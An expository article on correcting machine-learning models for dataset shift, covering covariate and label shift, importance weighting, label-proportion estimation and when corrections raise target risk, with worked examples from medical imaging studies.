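# Correcting for distribution shift, and when a wrong correction is worse than none

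## What dataset shift is and when a correction counts as harmful

Dataset shift is a difference between the population that supplied a model's training data and the population on which the model is later used. The two may differ in their mix of cases or in how inputs relate to labels. Economists met the problem in the 1970s, according to Kouw and Loog's *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019). They had fitted predictors of women's wages to data on women who had jobs, and the predictors did not generalize to all women because working women differed in age, education and number of children. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since built many methods to correct for such differences, often under the name of domain adaptation, but some of these corrections make the predictions worse.

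A classifier's performance can change a great deal when it moves from one hospital to another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and ran it on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on the NIH films. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted probabilities degraded much more than the ranking did. The calibration slope, which should be 1 when predictions match observed frequencies, was 0.047 on the NIH films.

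Of the Mount Sinai films, 34.2% were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, against 47 at the NIH, and most of its films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Technicians' metal markers differed between sites, and a second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on 99.95% of the NIH films. Mount Sinai's labelling software also used a looser rule than the NIH's, counting a film as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

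The study dates from 2018, but newer models have the same problem. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took three classifiers trained at Duke University and tested them on mammograms from Emory University. All three had a lower AUC at Emory. The main model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

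### Which part of the distribution moved

Write X for the input (the film) and Y for the label (pneumonia or not). Their joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first product multiplies how common each kind of film is by the probability of pneumonia given that film. The second multiplies the proportion of patients with or without pneumonia by the distribution of films in that group.

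Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, patients may be older, but a given film still implies the same probability of pneumonia. Label shift, also called prior shift or prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays fixed, as when pneumonia becomes rarer but the films of patients who have it look the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that both types hold one conditional distribution constant, which makes them fairly easy to treat mathematically and helps explain why researchers have studied them so much. Conditional shift is a change in P(X | Y), which a new scanner or a different marker can cause. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Mount Sinai's looser labelling rule is an example, since the same film could count as positive at one hospital and negative at the other.

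These types can overlap. When pneumonia becomes rarer, a suspicious X-ray is weaker evidence of it, so label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. It is therefore more useful to define concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) that class proportions alone do not explain. *Shift Happens* (2021), however, follows an older taxonomy and reserves the term for cases in which both conditional distributions change while P(X) or P(Y) does not. Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide. If the input determines the label with certainty, a change in class proportions leaves both conditional distributions unchanged and fits both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by defining covariate shift to require a change in P(X | Y).

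All four factors changed between Mount Sinai and the NIH, but a correction usually addresses only one. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes the practical consequence in radiology, where methods built to offset a change of scanner fail when the prevalence of the disease has changed.

### Working without target labels

Usually an engineer has labelled examples from the source, which is the population the training data came from, but only unlabelled inputs from the target, which is the population the model will run on. Images from a new hospital are easy to collect, but their labels are harder to get. In cancer screening, a biopsy result may come long after the model has scored the image.

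No method can succeed in this setting without an assumption about the shift. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, illustrates this with swapped labels. The target films would be exactly the same, but the best classifier would become the worst. Kouw and Loog similarly conclude in their review that each practical method has to assume some condition, so for every adaptive classifier there is a problem on which it fails.

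In an invented example, a third of the patients at the source hospital are ill, and a certain shadow appears on the films of 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. So 80% of patients with the shadow are ill, compared with 10% of patients without it. A model that has learned these figures classifies patients with the shadow as ill and the rest as healthy.

The target hospital now sends 10,000 unlabelled films, of which 1,070 show the shadow. Under label shift, the shadow still appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The only prevalence that yields 1,070 shadows is then 1%, with 80 from the 100 ill patients and 990 from the 9,900 healthy ones. Under covariate shift, 80% of the patients with the shadow are still ill, and so are 10% of the others, which gives 856 + 893 = 1,749 ill patients. The films fit both assumptions exactly. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*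 (2022) notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, and here they differ by a factor of about 17.

### Harm as a difference in target risk

To compare a corrected model with the original one needs a common yardstick. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each prediction given the true label, and the risk of a model is its expected loss, as Kouw and Loog explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018). Target risk is that expectation over the target population:

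R_T(h) = E_T[ ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

The baseline is the unadapted model, trained on source data and used on the target without change (many papers call it "source-only"). A correction is harmful when

R_T(corrected model) − R_T(unadapted model) > 0.

A corrected model should be compared with the uncorrected model at the new hospital. It may perform far worse there than the uncorrected model did at the old hospital and still be an improvement, because the uncorrected model would have done even worse at the new one.

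Suppose the engineer in the example assumes label shift and adjusts the model to a prevalence of 1%. The corrected model gives a patient with the shadow a 7.5% probability of illness, so it classifies everyone as healthy. Whether this correction helps depends on how the data actually shifted.

| What really changed | Ill patients in 10,000 | Errors, unadapted model | Errors, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
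| Class proportions (label shift) | 100 | 1,010 | 100 |
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | 1,749 | 1,107 | 1,749 |

The engineer's data, method and output are identical in both cases, but the correction lowers target risk, measured as the error rate, by 9.1 percentage points in one and raises it by 6.4 points in the other.

Even in the favourable row, the correction raises accuracy but reduces sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the model detects) to zero. The corrected model misses all 100 ill patients, whereas the unadapted model caught 80. The correction still improves log loss, which scores the probabilities themselves, because 7.5% is the right figure. The patients are missed because the 50% cut-off is badly suited to a disease this rare. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) distinguishes three consequences of ignoring a change in prevalence: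 miscalibrated probabilities, a decision threshold away from its optimum, and validation scores that no longer reflect performance where the model runs.

When prevalence is low, even a detector with high sensitivity and specificity can produce mostly false alerts. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes a detector of lung clots with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a centre where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alerts are false. Sometimes the user wants only the share of positives in the target, a task called quantification. False alarms and misses can then cancel out, and a correction may improve the estimated prevalence while making the individual classifications worse.

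Whether a correction appears to help or harm can depend on the metric, as a breast-screening study shows. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, matched the distribution of a model's scores on a new mammography scanner to the distribution on a reference scanner. The matching preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change the AUC. On one scanner, it raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, the index fell from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, well within the variation between their resamples. The method assumes that prevalence is roughly equal at both sites, and Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using it automatically when the cause of the shift is unclear.

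A shift can be detectable without harming a model's predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal representation of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs. A monitor of the representation still raised an alarm all six times. Across 30 artificial image distortions, one signal best predicted a worse Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), and a different signal best predicted a loss of AUC. Neither classifier had met the quality bar that the researchers set in advance, so the result bears on how to measure harm rather than on clinical practice.

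### Three causes of harm

Several earlier papers had reported adapted classifiers that did worse than the unadapted one. *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation* (2017) found that this tended to happen when the classifier's assumption did not hold. A false shift assumption, meaning that something the correction treats as fixed has changed, is probably the best-known cause of harmful corrections. Discussions often conflate it with two other causes, a misspecified predictive model and estimation error.

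The Duke and Emory counts show how a false assumption about the type of shift can produce a badly wrong correction. Under label shift, the model should wrongly flag the same share of benign images at both hospitals. It flagged 18 of 42 (43%) at Duke and 65 of 76 (86%) at Emory, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance even though the samples are small. A standard label-shift correction assumes that the Duke error rates hold at Emory and solves for the malignant share that would produce the number of flags there. Moffett and colleagues did not attempt this correction, but applying it to their counts gives a malignant share of 112% at Emory, where the true share was 26%. For the two comparison models, the same calculation gives 68% and 79%, which are also far too high but harder to notice as errors because they are possible values.

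A model is misspecified when its family does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels, and this can spoil a correction even when its shift assumption is true. In the shadow example, a model too rigid to separate patients sharply might fit the source best by predicting a 60% chance of illness for patients with the shadow and 20% for those without, when the true rates are 80% and 10%. The target is now a ward where 70% of patients are ill, P(X | Y) has not changed, and the engineer knows the 70% exactly. Adjusting for the new prevalence multiplies every patient's odds of illness by about 4.67, the ratio of the target's prior odds (7 to 3) to the source's (1 to 2). For a patient without the shadow, odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 6, a probability of 54%. The corrected model therefore classifies everyone as ill and misclassifies 30% of them, while the unadapted model misclassifies 17%.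 If the model had started from the true 10%, the adjustment would have raised it to 34% and changed no classification.

Misspecification has a different effect when the correction reweights training examples by their inputs. If the model family contains the true relation, the weights do not change the fitted relation, given enough data, so wrongly assuming covariate shift does little harm compared with no correction. If the model is misspecified, the weights make it fit more closely in the regions where they are large. This helps if P(Y | X) is the same in both populations, but can do harm if it is not.

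Estimation error comes from finite data, and it can make a correction harmful even when the shift assumption is right. A correction helps only if it removes more error than its own variance adds, and a small shift leaves little error to remove. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) simulated covariate shift at three strengths, with 40 random datasets for each, and compared a model built from many small decision trees with an importance-weighted version of the same model. Importance weighting weights each training example by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. The weights added noise and made predictions worse when the shift was minimal, but the weighted model had the lower error when the shift was strongest.

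More data reduces estimation error but not misspecification. A richer model family can fix misspecification, but it usually increases estimation error. Neither corrects a false shift assumption. Experiments seldom vary these things one at a time, so a single reported failure is hard to interpret. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), how strong a correction should be depends jointly on factors including the severity of the shift, the accuracy of the estimated weights, the noise and the degree of misspecification.

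Researchers have reached four conclusions about what to do. Some would choose the assumption that fits the problem, covariate shift or label shift, and reweight or adjust the model accordingly. Others would assume less, allowing inputs and labels to shift together under a weaker condition that includes both cases. A more sceptical group would leave the model alone unless there is good reason to expect a gain, since the unadapted model adds no new error. A fourth group would correct with a safeguard, as Kouw and Loog do in *Target Contrastive Pessimistic Discriminant Analysis* (2018), where the estimator departs from the source classifier only if doing so would not increase the risk on the given target samples under any possible labelling.

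## The case for reweighting training examples by their inputs

Under covariate shift, every labelled source example is still valid for the target, but the source contains too many examples of some kinds and too few of others. Importance weighting restores the target's proportions. Pollsters do much the same when they give young respondents extra weight because a survey reached too few of them.

### From target risk to weighted source risk

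Target risk is a sum over every combination of input and label (an integral, if the inputs are continuous):

R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by P_S(x, y) leaves the total the same but turns it into an average over the source:

R_T(h) = Σ P_S(x, y) · [P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

This holds for any type of shift, but it is of little use yet, since the ratio in brackets depends on target labels. Splitting both joint distributions gives

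P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · [P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | x)]

If P(Y | X) is stable, the second factor equals 1 and drops out. What remains is the importance weight w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), and the identity is

R_T(h) = E_S[ w(X) · ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

The right-hand side needs only labelled source examples and a ratio of input distributions, which unlabelled target inputs can supply. For any fixed model, the weighted average loss over the source sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of target risk. Training then selects the model with the lowest weighted average loss.

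In the hospital example, a third of the source patients had the shadow, compared with 10.7% of the target patients, so the weights are 0.32 for patients with the shadow and 1.34 for the rest. The unadapted model misclassifies 20% of source patients with the shadow and 10% of those without. Weighting these errors, as in the identity, gives an error rate of 11.07%, which matches the 1,107 errors in 10,000 that the model makes if covariate shift holds. The calculation uses no target labels. If the class proportions had changed instead, it would still give 1,107 errors, but the model would actually make 1,010.

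The derivation also divides by P_S(x, y), so the source must contain every kind of input that the target contains. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* states this as absolute continuity of the target's input distribution with respect to the source's. If a tenth of the target patients are children and the source has none, no weights can include children in the average, and the weighted risk describes only the other nine tenths.

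Kouw and Loog point to sample selection as a setting where P(Y | X) is known to be stable, because the source is a non-random sample from the same population that the model will serve. But the selection must depend only on the recorded inputs. If doctors referred patients for a scan because of something unrecorded, the selected patients could differ in P(Y | X) too. Kouw and Loog also link covariate shift to causality, saying that it suits problems where the inputs cause the label, such as predicting a disease from exposure to its risk factors.

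### A straight line fitted to a curve

An invented example shows how the weights change a fitted model. The true relationship is y = x², without noise, and the model is a line through the origin, y = θx. In the source, the input x is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, and in the target these probabilities are swapped.

No single θ fits both points, because the right slope is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Least squares averages the two slopes, with each slope's influence equal to its probability times x². In the source these influences are 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, which are equal, so the fitted θ is 1.5, halfway between the slopes. The importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for x = 1 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for x = 2. They change the influences to 0.2 and 3.2, which moves θ to 6.6/3.4, or about 1.94.

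| Fit | θ | Squared error on the source | Squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Weighted | 1.94 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Weighting cuts the target error by more than three quarters but raises the source error, because the line still cannot fit both points and now fits the one that matters in the target.

If the model also had an intercept, least squares with any positive weights would find the line y = 3x − 2, which passes through both points. Reweighting therefore produces the gain in the table only because the model without an intercept is misspecified.

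### When the weighted fit is best, and when it is not

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved when weighting helps parametric models, which have a fixed number of adjustable parameters. The models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The best weights minimize the expected Kullback–Leibler loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. In large samples, these weights are the ratio of target to source density if the model is misspecified, whereas equal weights, which give the ordinary unweighted fit, are best if the model is correct. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between these two extremes, and Shimodaira selects it with a variant of an information criterion.

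The first half follows from the identity. As the sample grows, a weighted fit approaches the parameters that minimize target risk, while an unweighted fit approaches those that minimize source risk. If the model is misspecified, these parameters generally differ, and more source data does not reduce the difference. In the two-point example, the difference adds 0.66 to the unweighted fit's target error at any sample size.

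When the model is correct, the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same parameters, so only their variance matters. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* derives the large-sample variance of weighted least squares. Applying its formula to a correct version of the two-point model (y = θx² plus noise of equal size at both points) shows that the weights raise the variance of the estimated θ by about 21%, with no benefit in return.

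The same formula can be used to compare bias with variance in the misspecified model. With 100 source examples and noise added to y, the unweighted fit has the lower expected target error only if the noise has a standard deviation above about 6. The values of y are only 1 and 4, so this example strongly favors weighting. If the model were only slightly wrong, the unweighted fit would have the lower error at much lower noise levels.

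Shimodaira's theorem left two gaps. It describes the limit of large samples, and it shows that the unweighted fit is best only among weighted likelihood fits. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, closed both for correct models. They proved that, once the sample passes a certain size, the unweighted fit's excess error (target risk above the best that the model could achieve) is at most of the order

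Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the two populations. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the source data leave the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in them costs on the target. Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method of any kind can do better than the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

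Their results for misspecified models support weighting, but less completely. They show that in some cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong parameters and the weighted fit to the right ones. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the weights, unlike their guarantee for the unweighted fit. Their proof that the weighted fit is nearly the best possible covers only specially constructed distributions and models.

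The case for reweighting depends heavily on how often models are correctly specified. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, hold that models used in practice are misspecified to some extent. Ge and colleagues reply that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct, which is part of the case for leaving the model unchanged.

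### Estimating the weights

An engineer can obtain the weights by counting when there are only two input values, but continuous inputs hardly ever coincide, so the ratio has to be estimated statistically. Most methods avoid estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other, because the division magnifies errors, as Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) warn in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*. Where the estimated source density is close to zero, a tiny error in it produces an enormous weight.

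**Kernel mean matching** looks for weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs on average. Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced it as a way to produce weights without estimating either distribution. In the two-point example, call the weights a (for x = 1) and b (for x = 2). The average weight must be 1, and the weighted source mean of x must equal the target mean of 1.8:

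0.8a + 0.2b = 1
0.8a + 0.4b = 1.8

The solution is a = 0.25 and b = 4, the true weights. In general a match of means is too weak, since two populations can share a mean and differ in spread. The method therefore matches the averages of a very large set of features at once, which it handles through a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For source inputs x₁ to x_n and target inputs z₁ to z_m, it minimizes

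(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j w_i · k(x_i, x_j) · w_j − (2/nm) Σ_i Σ_j w_i · k(x_i, z_j)

with no negative weights and an average weight close to 1. The second term favours source examples that lie near target inputs. The first discourages piling weight on source examples that resemble each other. This is a quadratic program with one unknown per source example, so it becomes impractical for large datasets, as Kouw and Loog note. It also yields a list of weights and no formula for new examples.

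**A classifier that separates source from target** can supply the weights as well. The engineer pools the inputs from both populations, labels each by its origin and trains a model such as logistic regression to predict that label. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = [P(target | x) / P(source | x)] · (n_S / n_T)

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs in the pool. With 100 source and 50 target inputs from the two-point example, the value x = 2 occurs 20 times in the source and 40 times in the target. The odds are 2, and multiplying by 100/50 gives the correct weight of 4. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, model neither input distribution explicitly, and they write the whole learning problem as one integrated optimization.

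The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than identifying most examples' origins correctly. A classifier that separates the populations too well also causes a problem. The network described earlier identified the hospital correctly on 99.95% of the NIH films. When a network can separate two hospitals almost perfectly, nearly every source film gets a weight close to zero, and a handful of unusual films dominate the training. The two populations then hardly overlap in the features that the network uses, and the coverage condition has failed in practice.

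**Direct ratio fitting** treats the weight as a function s(x) to learn from data. One version, from Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, chooses the function that brings the weighted source distribution closest to the target distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice this means making the average of log s(x) over the target inputs as large as possible while keeping the average of s(x) over the source at 1. Another version minimizes the squared difference between s(x) and the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but the importance-weighting identity removes it. Expanding the square leaves a cross term E_S[ s(X) · w(X) ], which equals E_T[ s(X) ], so the quantity to minimize is

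½ · (average of s² over source inputs) − (average of s over target inputs)

In the two-point example, setting the derivatives to zero again gives 0.25 and 4. Kato and colleagues used an unconstrained form of this method because it only requires solving linear equations.

Estimated weights add error to the fitted model. In the kernel-based results that Kato and colleagues cite, the error of the estimated ratio can shrink so slowly that halving it takes up to 16 times as much data, whereas an ordinary parameter estimate needs 4 times as much. To address this, they add a second, flexible model that predicts the label from the input. They use its predictions as labels for the target inputs and use the weighted source examples to correct its errors. The resulting estimate converges to the right parameters if either the weights or the second model is estimated consistently.

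### Choosing settings with weighted validation

Most training procedures have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty on complex models. The usual method is cross-validation, which involves splitting the labelled data into parts, training on all but one, measuring the loss on the part left out, and averaging over the parts. Applied to source data, this estimates source risk, so under covariate shift it can lead to the wrong model. In the two-point example, ordinary validation with plenty of data would give an error of 0.40 for the unweighted fit and 0.71 for the weighted one. This would favor the unweighted fit, even though its target error is more than four times that of the weighted fit.

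Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by that example's weight. In the example, this gives 0.85 and 0.19, which leads to the correct choice. Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out version is almost unbiased, meaning its expected value is the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the importance-weighting identity to the example left out. It holds for any loss, model and training method, but assumes that the weights are known and P(Y | X) is stable.

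Sugiyama and colleagues also tested the method in simulations in 2007. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and target inputs centred on 2, and used each type of validation to choose how strongly to apply the weights. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average target error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best possible choice each time would have given 0.069. The benefit was smaller in a classification problem, where the error rates were 13.2% for ordinary validation, 10.8% for weighted validation and 9.0% for the best choice. The results changed little when they estimated the weights.

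Their results on real data were less clear-cut. They used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, training a classifier on one session to recognize intended movements in a later one. Compared with the unweighted classifier, weighted training with weighted validation had a lower error on five sets, the same error on eight and a higher error on one. The test sets had between 30 and 126 trials, so some of the differences amount to only one or two trials. For each person, the gains tended to appear when the inputs had shifted most, as the theory predicts. In the simulations in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), averaging over several weighting strengths often did better than rules that pick a single one.

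Weighted validation cannot detect a false shift assumption. It uses the same weights as training and also relies on P(Y | X) staying the same, so if P(Y | X) has changed, the validation score is wrong too.

### What the weights cost in variance

When a few examples carry most of the weight, the fit depends mainly on those few. Effective sample size puts a number on this. If n labels have equal noise variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of m labels has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

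effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose that, in the two-point problem, 80 of 100 source examples have weight 0.25 and the other 20 have weight 4. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 325, so the effective sample size is 100²/325, or about 31. This is plausible because 20 examples carry four fifths of the weight.

The formula applies to an average, and a fitted parameter may lose more or less precision. In the two-point model, noise affects the estimate of the slope θ about as much with 100 weighted examples as with 56 unweighted ones. The loss is smaller than for an average because the heavily weighted examples have the larger x, which determines the slope more precisely.

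In large samples, the effective share of the data approaches 1 / E_S[w²]. This share can fall very quickly. Suppose that an input follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both populations, and that its mean moves by δ standard deviations. Then E_S[w²] = exp(δ²), and 1,000 examples count as follows:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Effective sample size of 1,000 examples |
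|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | less than 1 |

Small shifts in many inputs have the same effect as a large shift in one. With 20 independent inputs that each move by half a standard deviation, 1,000 weighted examples count as about 7. Such a shift has little effect on the unweighted fit if the model is correct. For linear regression in this setting, its excess error is only 25% higher than it would be without any shift, according to the formula from Ge and colleagues. In very large samples, the weighted fit's excess error would be more than a hundred times the unweighted fit's.

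A change in spread can be worse still. If the target variance is at least twice the source variance, the expected squared weight is infinite, and according to Kouw and Loog, an importance-weighted classifier converges only when it is finite. An engineer may not notice the problem because the rare inputs with enormous weights are probably missing from the source sample. The computed effective sample size can then be large when the true one is tiny. One remedy is to cap the weights. Liu and Guo (2025) proved in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* that a family of kernel methods with capped weights learns at a near-optimal rate when the model is correct, even if the true weights have no upper limit. They also obtained fast rates for misspecified models. Capping, like flattening all the weights towards 1, gives up part of the correction to gain stability.

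Weighting can help even when the effective sample size is small. In the line-fitting simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues, the two input distributions imply that full weighting reduces the 150 training points to an effective sample size of about 10. Choosing the strength of the weights by weighted validation still gave far lower errors than choosing it by ordinary validation, because a straight line fitted where most of the training data lay was very inaccurate in the target region.

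### Declining to weight is also a choice of weights

Proponents' strongest reply to these drawbacks is that leaving the training examples unweighted is not necessarily more cautious, because an unweighted fit is a weighted fit with every weight equal to 1. Shimodaira treats ordinary maximum likelihood as the case of uniform weights. Those weights equal the true ratio only if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, and an engineer with unlabelled target data can often see that the distributions differ. In the two-point example, the unweighted fit gives a fifth of the weight to inputs that make up four fifths of the target.

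This argument is strongest when the mix of source inputs was chosen for reasons unrelated to where the model will be used. Shimodaira names the design of experiments as one use for the weights. For example, a laboratory might test mostly low doses of a drug because they are cheaper. If the response to the dose is curved and the model is a straight line, the unweighted slope depends partly on which doses were cheap to test. That slope is hard to defend as the neutral answer for patients who will take high doses.

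Still, uniform weights are a better default than arbitrary ones. They give the largest possible effective sample size, require no estimation, and are the best weights when the model is correct. The argument therefore persuades mainly people who already think their model is too simple for the data. Similarly, *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (Gretton, Smola and colleagues, 2009) found that kernel mean matching gave its largest and most consistent gains when the learning algorithm produced a simpler model than the data seemed to call for. Theory published by Ge and colleagues in 2024 leads to a similar conclusion.

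## The case for adjusting for changed class proportions

During an outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease, although the disease produces the same cough as before. A model trained before the outbreak underestimates how likely coughing patients are to have the disease. Weighting training examples by their inputs cannot fix this, because P(Y | X) has changed. But if the shift is a pure label shift, an engineer needs only the new class proportions to correct the model.

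### Correcting the predicted probabilities

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of inputs within a class in the source is

P_S(x | y) = P_S(y | x) · P_S(x) / P_S(y)

The same equation holds in the target, with T in place of S. Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for the target probability gives

P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x) · [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] · [P_S(x) / P_T(x)]

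The last factor is the same for every class, and the class probabilities must add up to 1, so the engineer never has to calculate it. The engineer only has to multiply each predicted probability by w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y) and divide each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose half the patients in the source were ill, but only 10% in the target are. The model gives a new patient an 80% probability of illness. The ratios of target to source proportions are 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for illness and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for health. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for illness and 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.36 for health. The adjusted probability of illness is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. With a cut-off of 50%, the adjusted model classifies a patient as ill only if the original score was above 0.90.

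The engineer could also retrain the model. Under label shift, the importance weight for a source example reduces to w(y), the ratio for its class. But Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, found that adjusting the outputs worked better than retraining. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-LT, where a few classes supply most of the pictures, and tested them on equal numbers from every class. With the true target proportions, the adjustment raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.4%. A network retrained on examples sampled in the target proportions reached only 30.0%. They retrained one network per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the adjustment was more accurate in all four such comparisons. A likely reason is that importance weights lose their effect on deep networks late in training, a finding from earlier work that Zhang, Batista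 and Kanhere (2026) cite in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*.

### Recovering the proportions from the model's errors

Sometimes a disease registry or a survey supplies the target proportions. Otherwise the engineer has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs, and counting the model's predictions is not good enough. Suppose that on held-out source data a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and that it flags 18% of patients in the target. If π is the share who are ill, then

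0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.18

and π = 0.08/0.80 = 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so the raw count comes to nearly twice the true prevalence. The source error rates still apply in the target because label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged. If the error rates had drifted, 18% would imply some other prevalence.

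With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. Let q list the shares of target inputs that the model assigns to each class. Then

q = C · w, so w = C⁻¹ · q

For a source with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the equations in the example are

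0.45 w(ill) + 0.05 w(healthy) = 0.18
0.05 w(ill) + 0.45 w(healthy) = 0.82

The solution is 0.2 and 1.8, the same ratios that turned 80% into 31%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this estimate converges to the true proportions as the data grow. The model can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. A model that flagged 60% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones would fail this condition, because it would flag 60% of all patients whatever the prevalence.

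A confusion matrix that is barely invertible is also a problem because it magnifies errors. With two classes, the calculation divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example this difference is 0.80, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flags becomes an error of 1.25 points in the estimated prevalence. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the same error would become 10 points.

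Inversion can even produce impossible class proportions. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 80% of the time in each of two classes and happens to assign every input in the target sample to the first. Inversion then estimates the class proportions as 4/3 and −1/3. One simple remedy is to clip these values to the valid range, but Sipka and colleagues instead search only among valid proportions for those that make the observed predictions most probable. The choice of method matters a great deal when there are many classes. On ImageNet-LT, plain inversion cut accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%, while the constrained search, using the model's average probabilities instead of its hard classifications, raised it to 35.9%. The experiment changed only the class proportions, so a false assumption about the shift cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

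### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, stabilize the inversion by pulling the weights towards 1, the value they have when nothing has shifted. They write each weight as 1 + θ and define b as the change in the shares of predictions between source and target, so that b = C · θ. They then choose the θ that minimizes

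‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖

where the bars denote the length of a vector. The first term makes the estimate fit the predictions, and the second penalizes large shifts. The factor Δ reflects how uncertain the confusion matrix is, so a poorly measured matrix leads to a smaller correction. Plain inversion carries an error guarantee only above a certain sample size, whereas this estimator has one at any size.

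A second step applies only part of the estimated shift, using weights 1 + λθ with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.2 and 1.8 to 0.6 and 1.4, which corresponds to a prevalence of 30%, halfway between the source's 50% and the estimated 10%. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove a bound on how far the retrained classifier's target risk can exceed the best achievable. Apart from the ordinary error of training on a finite sample, the bound is

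(1 − λ) · ‖θ‖ + λ · ε

Here ‖θ‖ is the size of the true shift and ε is the likely error in estimating it. Full weighting gives a smaller bound than no weighting when the shift is larger than the error, and a larger bound when the shift is smaller.

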